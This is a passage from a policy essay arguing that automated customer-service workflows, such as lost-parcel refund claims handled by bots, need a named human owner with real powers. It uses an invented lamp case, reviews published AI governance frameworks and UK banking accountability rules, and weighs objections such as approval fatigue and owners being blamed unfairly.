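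A company can adopt the rule without anyone else's agreement, because a case that no other company has accepted simply stays where it is. Take the earlier invented example, in which each bot settles 10% of cases and 70% go on to the next company. Suppose only company A adopts the rule, B and C never accept anything, and A's staff decide every case that its bot would have referred. Suppose also that nobody gives up while waiting for them. The chances of a decision from each starting point are then:

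*a* = 0.10 + 0.70 = 80%

*c* = 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 66%

*b* = 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.66 ≈ 56%

With only bots, the figure was 33% wherever the customer started. Most of the improvement costs B and C nothing, so A has good reason to get the carrier's share of the work into a contract.

### The register entry for lost parcels

The following entry is invented, as are the people in it. It belongs to the lamp seller, which in this version trades in Britain.

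| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | A buyer whose parcel hasn't arrived gets a refund, a replacement or a written refusal |
| Named owner | Miriam Okafor, head of customer care |
| Deputy | Tom Ellery, customer care manager, whenever Okafor is off duty |
| Technical owner | Dev Rao, who runs the website bot and its connections |
| Reviewer | Helen Marsh, internal audit, who reports to the finance director |
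| Stop | Can have any referral rule removed within an hour; cases then go to staff |
| Inspect | Chats, order and payment records, carrier scans, delivery photos and van locations |
| Correct | Can refund, replace, overturn a refusal, fix a record or change a rule |
| Explain | Sends written reasons to buyers and answers the ombudsman |
| Spend | Up to £500 a case and £20,000 a month; beyond that, the finance director decides the same day |
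| Counterparts | The carrier's claims manager; the disputes team leader at the seller's own bank |
| Claims under £100 | The bot refunds them at once, within Okafor's monthly limit |
| Alerts to the owner | The carrier sends no new evidence within one working day; a buyer contacts a bot again about an open case; a card dispute arrives; five days pass without a decision |
| Deadline | Seven days from the buyer's first report to either company |
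| If the deadline passes | The system pays the refund, up to £500, and notifies Okafor and Marsh |

The £100 limit comes from comparing the cost of an investigation with what it saves. Let *r* be the cost of investigating a claim, *f* the share of claims that are false and *v* the value of the goods. If an investigation catches every false claim, it saves *fv* on average, so it is worth doing only when:

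*v* > *r*/*f*

If an investigation costs £10 and one claim in ten is false, the limit is £100. If word gets round and false claims rise to one in five, the limit drops to £50. Real investigations also miss some false claims and lead to some honest ones being refused, both reasons to set the limit higher.

### One lamp, three companies

On Monday morning the buyer tells the carrier's bot that the lamp hasn't come. Originally, the bot replied with a link to the seller. Now, under the contract, it creates a case number and offers the case to the seller. The carrier holds the case until the seller's system accepts it ten minutes later. The system accepts all such cases because British law normally makes the seller responsible for them. The buyer gets a message with the case number, Okafor's name and a promise of a decision by the following Monday.

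Okafor doesn't know about the case yet. Because the lamp cost more than £100, one of her staff takes the case and asks the carrier for the delivery photo and the van's location. On Tuesday the carrier's system replies "delivered", which is the entry the buyer disputes. Repeating that entry isn't new evidence, so Okafor receives an alert at the end of the working day.

Okafor can refund the buyer at once, because the seller has no good evidence that the lamp arrived. She can also call the carrier's claims manager, which could help her recover the money. She calls, and he finds that the van stopped in the next street and the photo shows somebody else's front door. On Wednesday she refunds the £140 and claims it back from the carrier under the contract. She also checks for other complaints from the same delivery round, and asks Rao to remove the carrier's link from the bot's replies about disputed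 deliveries.

Suppose instead that the van was at the right address and the carrier has a signature in the buyer's name. Okafor may still decide to pay, or she may refuse in writing, enclosing the evidence and explaining how to appeal. A photo of the box in the porch would be weaker grounds for refusal, since a thief could have taken the box before the buyer got it.

The buyer can now take the refusal and the case number to the card issuer, which has to make its own decision. The seller has no direct contract with the issuer, because the card network and the seller's bank stand between them, but the seller has already made its decision and isn't trying to pass the case on.

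The issuer needs its own register entry for disputed card payments. The owner named there should get an alert whenever the bot is about to send someone back to a seller that has already refused, or asks a credit card customer for a seller's refusal, which section 75 doesn't require. That owner can pay the claim, or reject it, giving reasons and directing the customer to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

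If Okafor and her deputy had both missed the alert, the system would have refunded the buyer the following Monday, and Marsh would have wanted to know why.

### What published frameworks require

None of the four best-known frameworks and products would require that register entry. Most call for clear responsibilities but let the organisation decide whether to assign them to a person.

Singapore's government launched the IMDA framework in January 2026, and version 1.5 followed in May. The framework is guidance, not law. IMDA recommends that every agent be "tied to a supervising agent, a human user, or an organisational department", so a company could follow that advice without naming anyone. Its advice on customers is stronger. IMDA recommends that companies give people who deal with an agent the "human contact points who are responsible for the agents", for use when the agent malfunctions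 or they are dissatisfied with a decision. IMDA doesn't say that the contact must be able to change the decision.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework calls for documented roles that are clear to "individuals and teams throughout the organization", and for executives to take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. It also calls for companies to assign responsibility for shutting down a system that isn't working as intended. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published the same year, requires top management to assign responsibilities and authorities and communicate them internally. Companies can seek certification against it. A company could follow either document by assigning responsibility to its customer care department, without naming a person.

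Microsoft goes further in one respect, by enforcing the rule in its software. Nobody can create an agent identity without a sponsor, whom Microsoft's *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities* describes as an accountable human user. The requirement is looser elsewhere in Microsoft's documentation. A sponsor can be a group, which might be a mailing list, and every member then has the sponsor's powers. One agent can have up to 100 sponsors. If an employee creates an agent through an application without naming a sponsor, that employee generally becomes the sponsor.

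| Source | Must one person be named? | Can customers object? | Does it cover other companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA | No, a department is enough | Yes, to a human contact | Yes, through contract terms |
| NIST | No, roles are enough | Yes, through feedback and appeal processes | Yes, through policies on third-party risk |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No, roles are enough | They can report harmful effects | Yes, by dividing responsibilities with partners and suppliers |
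| Microsoft | No, a group is enough | No provision | Guests from outside can be sponsors |

Under Microsoft's scheme, an agent's sponsor is also responsible for its purpose, access and continued existence, but not for the buyer's £140. A recorded phone menu without an agent identity wouldn't need a sponsor.

### How many organisations have owners?

No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have counted how many customer workflows have a named owner. The closest surveys covered AI agents or AI governance in general. Several come from companies that sell software or advice on the subject, and all rely on respondents' accounts of their own organisations.

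The most hopeful figure is the 85% of IT professionals who claimed, in a survey by the software company Ivanti, that every AI agent had a named owner. In the same survey, reported in The Executive Brief's *42% of leaders hide AI use*, only 42% described ownership as clear. If the same people answered both questions, at least 43% claimed that every agent had a named owner but didn't describe ownership as clear. Ivanti (2026) surveyed 1,500 IT professionals in February and March, all at organisations with 500 or more employees, so the figures don't cover small firms.

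The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, asked 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026 who takes responsibility when an agent does something unintended. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports that 28% named security or IT and 25% named development or engineering. Only 18% named business or product owners, who are the most likely to have authority over a refund, and 15% weren't sure. The sample is small, and people who work in IT may be more likely to name IT.

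According to Enterprise DNA, 17% of respondents to a survey by the technology news site VentureBeat said no role was formally accountable for AI across their company. Almost a third said the lack of a single accountable owner was their biggest obstacle to governing AI.

Surveys that ask broader questions about governance get worse results. Gartner (2025) found that 13% of IT application leaders strongly agreed that they had the right structures to manage AI agents. Deloitte (2026) reported that about 80% of organisations lacked mature governance for agents. These figures are compatible with Ivanti's 85%, because a company can record an owner for every agent and have little other governance in place.

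### Testing whether the ownership is real

A company can learn more about its workflow owners by using test customers. The seller could place an order, arrange for the carrier to mark it as delivered but keep the parcel, then have a volunteer report it missing and follow every instruction. Some tests should start on a Sunday and others while the owner is on holiday. Some should start with the carrier or the card issuer, if those companies agree to take part. The volunteer records whether a person made a decision and whether that person could have granted the refund.

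A few successful tests are weak evidence that a process works. A process that fails one customer in ten would still pass 30 tests in a row about 4% of the time. Test customers are better at finding a broken route than at measuring how often real customers get stuck.

A reviewer can find out what happened to real customers by picking cases at random and tracing each one from the first report to the decision. The sample should come from everyone who reported a missing parcel, including those whose chats the bot recorded as contained. Dayos's fortnightly audits look at actions its agent took, which suits an IT helpdesk, but in a referral loop the problem is that nobody made a decision. The reviewer may have to phone some of the customers, since the seller's records will end at the carrier's link.

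The most useful single measure is the time until a person decides, counted from the customer's first report to any of the companies. The company should track the share of reports decided within seven days, because an average leaves out reports that never get a decision. If 100 buyers report missing parcels, and 80 get a decision after two days while 20 never get one, the average time to a decision is two days, but the share decided within seven days is 80%. The company should count automatic refunds separately, because they resolve the buyer's problem without showing that any person was paying attention.

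Okafor's staff could meet any deadline by upholding "delivered" in every dispute after 30 seconds, without properly checking what happened. IMDA recommends tracking how often people overrule an agent and how long they take to review its work, since very few reversals or very quick reviews may be signs of such rubber-stamping.

The reviewer can also test the owner's powers directly. Marsh could pick a closed case and ask Okafor to produce the complete file, explain the decision and reverse it. She could then ask Okafor to have one referral rule removed, and time how long that takes. If Okafor has to raise a ticket and wait for Rao's team to schedule the work, she does not in practice have the power to stop the workflow. Marsh could also spend a few minutes each month comparing the register with the payroll to catch any owner who has left.

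## Does naming an owner work?

No published trial seems to compare bot workflows that have a named owner with similar ones that don't. The nearest evidence comes from British banking, where firms have had to name responsible managers since 2016, and from psychology experiments on people who expect to justify their decisions. Almost none of it concerns customer service bots. Most objections to named owners, and most replies to those objections, are arguments rather than findings.

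A trial would be awkward to run because an owner may help most by changing a rule that affects every customer. Suppose a retailer gave a random half of its missing-parcel claims to a named owner, who then removed the carrier's link from the bot's replies. Buyers in the other half would benefit too, so the trial might show no difference between the halves. Researchers would have to assign owners to whole workflows or companies, perhaps with staggered starting dates, and compare how many customers got a decision in time.

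### Named managers in British finance

After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It concluded that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in March 2016 and later covered insurers and most other financial firms.

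Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what that person answers for. The firm also draws up a map of who is responsible for what. It must assign certain duties, such as answering for its approach to outsourcing. Regulators approve senior managers before they take up their posts, and each manager must take reasonable steps to control their part of the business. Managers can delegate work, but they must take reasonable steps when they do.

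In the British version of the lamp case, the regime would cover the card issuer if it is a bank, but not the carrier. A senior manager is also further removed from the buyer than a named owner. Senior managers answer mainly to regulators, and one who runs a bank's operations is unlikely to read a single buyer's file.

#### What the regulators found

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, surveyed 140 firms. According to its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), 94% of the senior managers who responded said the regime had changed behaviour in the industry for the better. The PRA advised caution about the results because it was surveying firms it regulates.

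The Banking Standards Board, which was independent of the regulators, asked bank employees whether their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This is better evidence because employees had less reason to praise the regime. But the mix of employees surveyed was changing, and there was no comparison with banks outside the regime.

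Other figures show success less clearly. Firms must tell the PRA when they discipline someone for breaking its conduct rules. In about four and a half years, they reported only 16 such cases among senior managers, who held roughly 7,850 posts. Firms also cut the pay of responsible individuals after nearly 400 serious events between 2014 and 2018, but the PRA couldn't tell whether the regime had any effect beyond that of earlier pay rules. Some firms did say they had improved handovers between senior managers, which is one of the points where ownership of a workflow can lapse.

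About three years after the regime began, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, interviewed 45 people at 15 banks and building societies for its *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report*. It also spoke to trade associations and regulators, but didn't check the accounts it heard against documents. Senior managers at every firm could explain what they were accountable for, but many were unsure what "reasonable steps" meant in their own business and wanted more guidance. The FCA replied that no list could cover every situation. Some firms also described an early culture of fear that had largely faded.

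#### Few penalties

Enforcement has been rare. MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* (2020) reports 34 investigations and one fine under the regime by September 2020. According to later FCA figures, 32 investigations of senior managers closed between January 2022 and autumn 2024. Two led to a fine or public censure, and 28 ended without formal action. The FCA counted the other two in neither group because it had dropped the relevant allegations before the investigations closed.

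The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2024) put the share of cases closed without action at 93%, and contrasted this with the FCA chief executive's goal of one third. The FCA has since opened more cases. Another law firm, Ashurst, counted seven against senior managers between November 2024 and July 2025, compared with one in the first ten months of 2024.

These numbers fit two opposite explanations. Managers may behave well because they fear an investigation, or they may have learned that an investigation seldom leads to anything. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the regulators have acknowledged that the regime works better as a deterrent than as a source of fines. They may be right, but the enforcement figures can't confirm it because they don't include misconduct that was deterred.

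Ten years on, the UK government wants to halve the regime's administrative burden while keeping the individual accountability of named managers "robust", according to its *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response*. A bill to remove some of the more prescriptive requirements had reached committee stage in the House of Lords by July 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026).

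#### The same managers and AI

According to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow, the House of Commons Treasury Committee told the FCA in January 2026 to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on senior managers' accountability for harm caused by AI. The guidance was to include how much assurance the FCA expects from them. The FCA published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October, without proposing new rules. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) explains that the FCA expects senior managers to take reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their own areas.

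Some firms followed poor practice by deploying AI tools before deciding how to govern them. When risks emerged, there was no clear way to escalate a problem or challenge a decision, and adding governance afterwards still left gaps. The FCA also expects a firm to be able to say who oversees an AI model day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying it, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). This is close to the split between a technical owner and a named owner.

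Managers still have no clear answer about how much checking is enough. The FCA describes its examples as "illustrative" and "non-exhaustive", according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA in which 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. The survey covers only firms that chose to respond.

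### How being answerable affects judgement

Psychologists have tested something narrower than the banking regime: whether people make better judgements when they know they will have to justify them. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*. They concluded that people are most likely to think carefully and self-critically if they learn they will be accountable before they form an opinion, and if the person they must answer to:

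- has views they don't know
- cares about accuracy
- cares about how they reached the judgement, more than about a particular result
- is reasonably well informed
- has a legitimate reason for asking

Under other conditions, being answerable can worsen people's judgment. They tend to shift their views towards what the listener wants to hear if they know what that is, and to look for ways to defend what they did if they have already committed themselves.

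Both problems could affect Miriam Okafor, the invented owner of the lamp seller's lost-parcel workflow. Her reviewer reports to the finance director. If everyone knows the finance director wants fewer refunds, Okafor may get better at finding reasons to refuse them. The reviewer would be a better audience if she reported to someone who doesn't have to fund the refunds. And if Okafor wrote the referral rule, she may defend it when she should be testing it.

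People who expect to explain their decisions can also be distracted by irrelevant details. In *Accountability: A Social Magnifier of the Dilution Effect* (1989), Tetlock and Boettger found that such details made people rely less on relevant evidence, especially when they expected to justify their predictions. An owner with a thick case file might likewise give the delivery photo less weight because of the buyer's tone. A short list of the evidence that matters would help more than a longer file.

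*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) describes an experiment closer to the work of overseeing a bot, in which people used an automated aid in a simulated flight task. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions were less likely to follow the aid when it was wrong and less likely to miss problems it hadn't flagged. This suggests that the seller should hold Okafor accountable for whether buyers get the right decision, since an owner who answers mainly for speed has little reason to question "delivered".

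An owner can answer for the method, the result, or both. *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared these options with more than a thousand forecasters over ten months. Those who answered for results made more accurate forecasts than those who answered for their method, but answering for method helped people share what they knew. Combining the two kept some of each benefit. These findings qualify the earlier preference for judging people on their method, at least when the work goes on for months and the results eventually become known.

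Often, nobody finds out whether a refund decision was right. If Okafor refuses an honest buyer who then gives up, nobody tells her she was wrong. To find such mistakes, the reviewer would have to reopen some refusals and look for new evidence. Participants in the experiments also had the power to make their decisions, so the experiments can't show what happens when an owner is answerable but has no power to act.

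### Approving every case or owning the workflow

Some of the strongest objections to human oversight concern a person who must approve every action a machine takes. A named owner has a different job. Suppose, using invented figures, that a large retailer receives 400 missing-parcel claims a day and each takes ten minutes to check properly.

In the first arrangement, a bot recommends an answer to every claim and one employee must approve them all, with about a minute for each over seven hours. In the second, the bot refunds the cheaper half of the claims at once, and five staff decide the other 200. The named owner handles the eight that trigger an alert and reads 20 randomly chosen closed cases a week.

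| | Person who approves every case | Owner of the workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | 400 recommendations a day, about a minute each | Eight alerts a day and 20 closed cases a week, ten minutes each |
| Can change | The answer in front of them | The referral rule, the staffing and past decisions |
| Answers for | Each approval | Whether buyers get a proper decision |

The owner can discover a bad rule without reading every case. If the rule traps one buyer in ten, a random weekly sample of 20 cases has an 88% chance of including at least one trapped buyer. If it traps one in 100, the chance is only 18% in any one week but 91% over 12 weeks. The owner still has to recognise the problem when it appears.

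#### Authority without understanding

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes organisations where somebody signs off every decision without anyone understanding it. The paper is about software companies, where AI agents write code, automated checks test it and an employee approves it. A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision has gone ahead and no one had both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. Capacity includes time, attention and access to the underlying evidence, so even an expert can lack it when busy.

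Let *G* be the number of decisions that need approval in a day, and *H* the number a person can properly check. While *G* is no larger than *H*, the approver can understand each one. Once *G* exceeds *H* by some factor *τ*, which depends on the work, Romanchuk and Bondar argue that approval becomes a ritual:

*G* > *τH*

At the retailer, one employee can check 42 claims a day (420 minutes divided by ten), so *G* is more than nine times *H*.

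They argue that adding automated checks can make matters worse, because a tired approver reads the green ticks instead of the evidence. In the lamp case, a screen might show ticks for "carrier confirms delivery", "address matches" and "order complete", all of which could come from the same disputed tracking entry.

None of this rests on data. Romanchuk and Bondar say their claim needs no measurement of *τ*, and their case study is a schematic example. They also say partial checking is impossible once the limit is passed, which seems too strong. An employee with time for 42 proper checks could check the 42 riskiest claims and remain responsible for those, if the company let the rest go through without a signature.

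The argument is also weaker for customer service than for software. AI agents can produce as much code as a company will pay for, but the number of missing-parcel claims depends mostly on how many parcels go missing, so the retailer could hire ten employees to check every claim. That might change if customers began to use AI agents to file claims.

More importantly, the argument holds only if nobody owns the decisions as a group. Romanchuk and Bondar say one solution is to assign ownership of a batch of decisions, or of a whole system, provided the organisation accepts that some individual decisions will be wrong. So their objection counts against relying on the approver in the example and in favour of having an owner. It would apply again if the company gave Okafor 30 workflows, because the alerts alone would be more than she could read.

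#### People who stop checking

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and engineer at Amazon Security, makes a related objection from experience. He told The Register that a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard", according to CXM's *Big Tech is Increasingly Moving Beyond ‘Human in the Loop’* (2026). He compared approvers to an emergency nurse who jumps at every alarm on the first day and within months tunes most of them out. Nothing goes wrong for a while, so this inattention becomes normal practice.

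The summary gives no figures to support this, and Amazon sells AI agents, which are worth more to customers who don't have to approve every step. But Brandwine still wants humans to be responsible. He proposes narrow permissions, automated limits and a complete audit trail, and says that if his agent writes a script that causes an outage, "that's still my responsibility". His position allows for a named owner and arguably requires one.

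*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects the problem to decades of research on automation. People who keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention, an effect known as "approval fatigue". They are also more likely to agree with a machine's answer if they see it before forming their own. Over time, they lose the skills they would need to notice a mistake. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a version of this as the irony of automation, in which the operator is less prepared for the machine to fail the more the machine does.

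Their position paper draws on other people's studies, and much of its recent evidence concerns programmers. They also warn of a feedback loop, in which a company trains its AI system on the responses of people who no longer check properly. A customer service bot trained on approvals from tired reviewers could learn that sending buyers to the carrier is fine.

Owners could also lose their skill, although the argument about volume doesn't apply to them. Okafor may have handled claims for years before her promotion, but after two years of reading summaries she might no longer be able to tell a good delivery photo from a useless one. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that companies train people to recognise fatigue, rotate them and preserve their knowledge of the work. Okafor could decide a few ordinary claims herself each week, looking at the evidence before the bot's recommendation.

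### An owner who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish raises a problem that does apply to the owner. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that a person near an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, even if that person had little control over it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's case, the person is harmed and the system's reputation is protected.

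One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with. They made serious mistakes, but the design of the automation had helped put them in that position. Her evidence is a set of histories like this one, which show that the pattern occurs but not how often.

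A company could deliberately use a named owner as a crumple zone. Okafor's company, for example, could put her name in every message, give her no say over the supplier's software, and dismiss her when a newspaper picks up a customer's story. The technology executives in IBM's survey who answered for AI systems they didn't fully control were already in a similar position. An owner in that position also has a motive to hide problems, which would defeat the purpose of naming an owner.

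The best reply is to separate having to explain a failure from being at fault for it. Okafor can owe the buyer an explanation and a refund for a parcel the carrier lost, without being to blame for the loss. The banking regime makes a similar distinction with its test of whether a manager took reasonable steps. It also shows the weakness of the reply, because many senior managers didn't know what those steps were and some firms went through a period of fear.

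A written record would make the distinction easier to apply. If Okafor asks for access to the carrier's photos and the finance director refuses to pay for it, the refusal should go in the register under the finance director's name, and the director then answers for decisions made without the photos. The record won't stop a company determined to find a scapegoat, but it gives the owner something to show a regulator or an employment tribunal.

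### Scripts and higher prices

Adam Levitin, a Georgetown law professor, doubts that employees who are bound by scripts or lack authority would solve customers' problems. He also warns that the cost of complying with New York City's proposal may raise prices, according to the National Law Review.

Levitin's point about scripts is right, and it supports naming an owner, because an owner can change the script. If an owner can't, the objection applies to them as much as to anyone in a call centre.

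Giving every customer a person to talk to and giving each workflow an owner both cost money, but not equally. Suppose the large retailer ships ten million orders a year and one in 100 leads to a missing-parcel claim, which gives about 400 claims per working day. The other figures are also invented:

| What the retailer pays for | Cost per order |
|---|---|
| An employee to answer every question (one order in five, £4 each) | 80p |
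| A proper check of every missing-parcel claim (£10 each) | 10p |
| A full-time owner at £60,000 a year | 0.6p |

Most of the expense comes from staffing conversations that a bot could have handled, such as questions about opening hours. Deciding the disputed claims costs much less, and the owner adds less than a penny per order. A shop with 50,000 orders a year would pay £1.20 per order for the same full-time owner, so it would have to give the job to somebody who also does other work. Buyers already bear some of this cost. When a buyer gives up on a £140 lamp, the company saves money only because the buyer takes the loss.

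### When an owner could be expected to help

Nobody has measured how many workflows one person can own. In the retailer example, the alerts and the weekly sample take ten hours a week, so an owner with a 35-hour week could manage three such workflows and have five hours left to change rules and talk to the carrier. A fourth would bring the total to 40 hours, and the owner would have to skim the alerts and samples. A company can do the same calculation with its own figures, and should repeat it whenever the number of alerts rises.

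An owner who can't stop a rule can only approve or reject the cases it produces, and is back in the same position as the exhausted approver.

A budget matters most when many orders go wrong at once. Okafor's £20,000 a month would cover 142 lamps at £140 each. If the carrier lost a van with 200 of them, she would need £28,000, and the buyers shouldn't have to wait until next month. The finance director's same-day decision is therefore part of her power to correct outcomes, and it should have its own deadline.

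Information can be hard to get even inside the owner's company. In large firms, knowledge of an AI system is often split between technology, operations, compliance and risk teams, according to Mondaq's *Cultures Reshaped By Automation*. The owner needs one file that brings together what these teams know, along with evidence from outside the disputed record.

Finally, the company should agree in advance what the owner won't be blamed for. Okafor should answer for ignoring an alert, leaving a bad rule in place after learning about it, or refusing a claim without looking at the evidence. She shouldn't lose her job because a driver scanned a parcel at the wrong house, or because the supplier changed its bot without telling her. In those cases she still has to refund the buyer and explain what happened.
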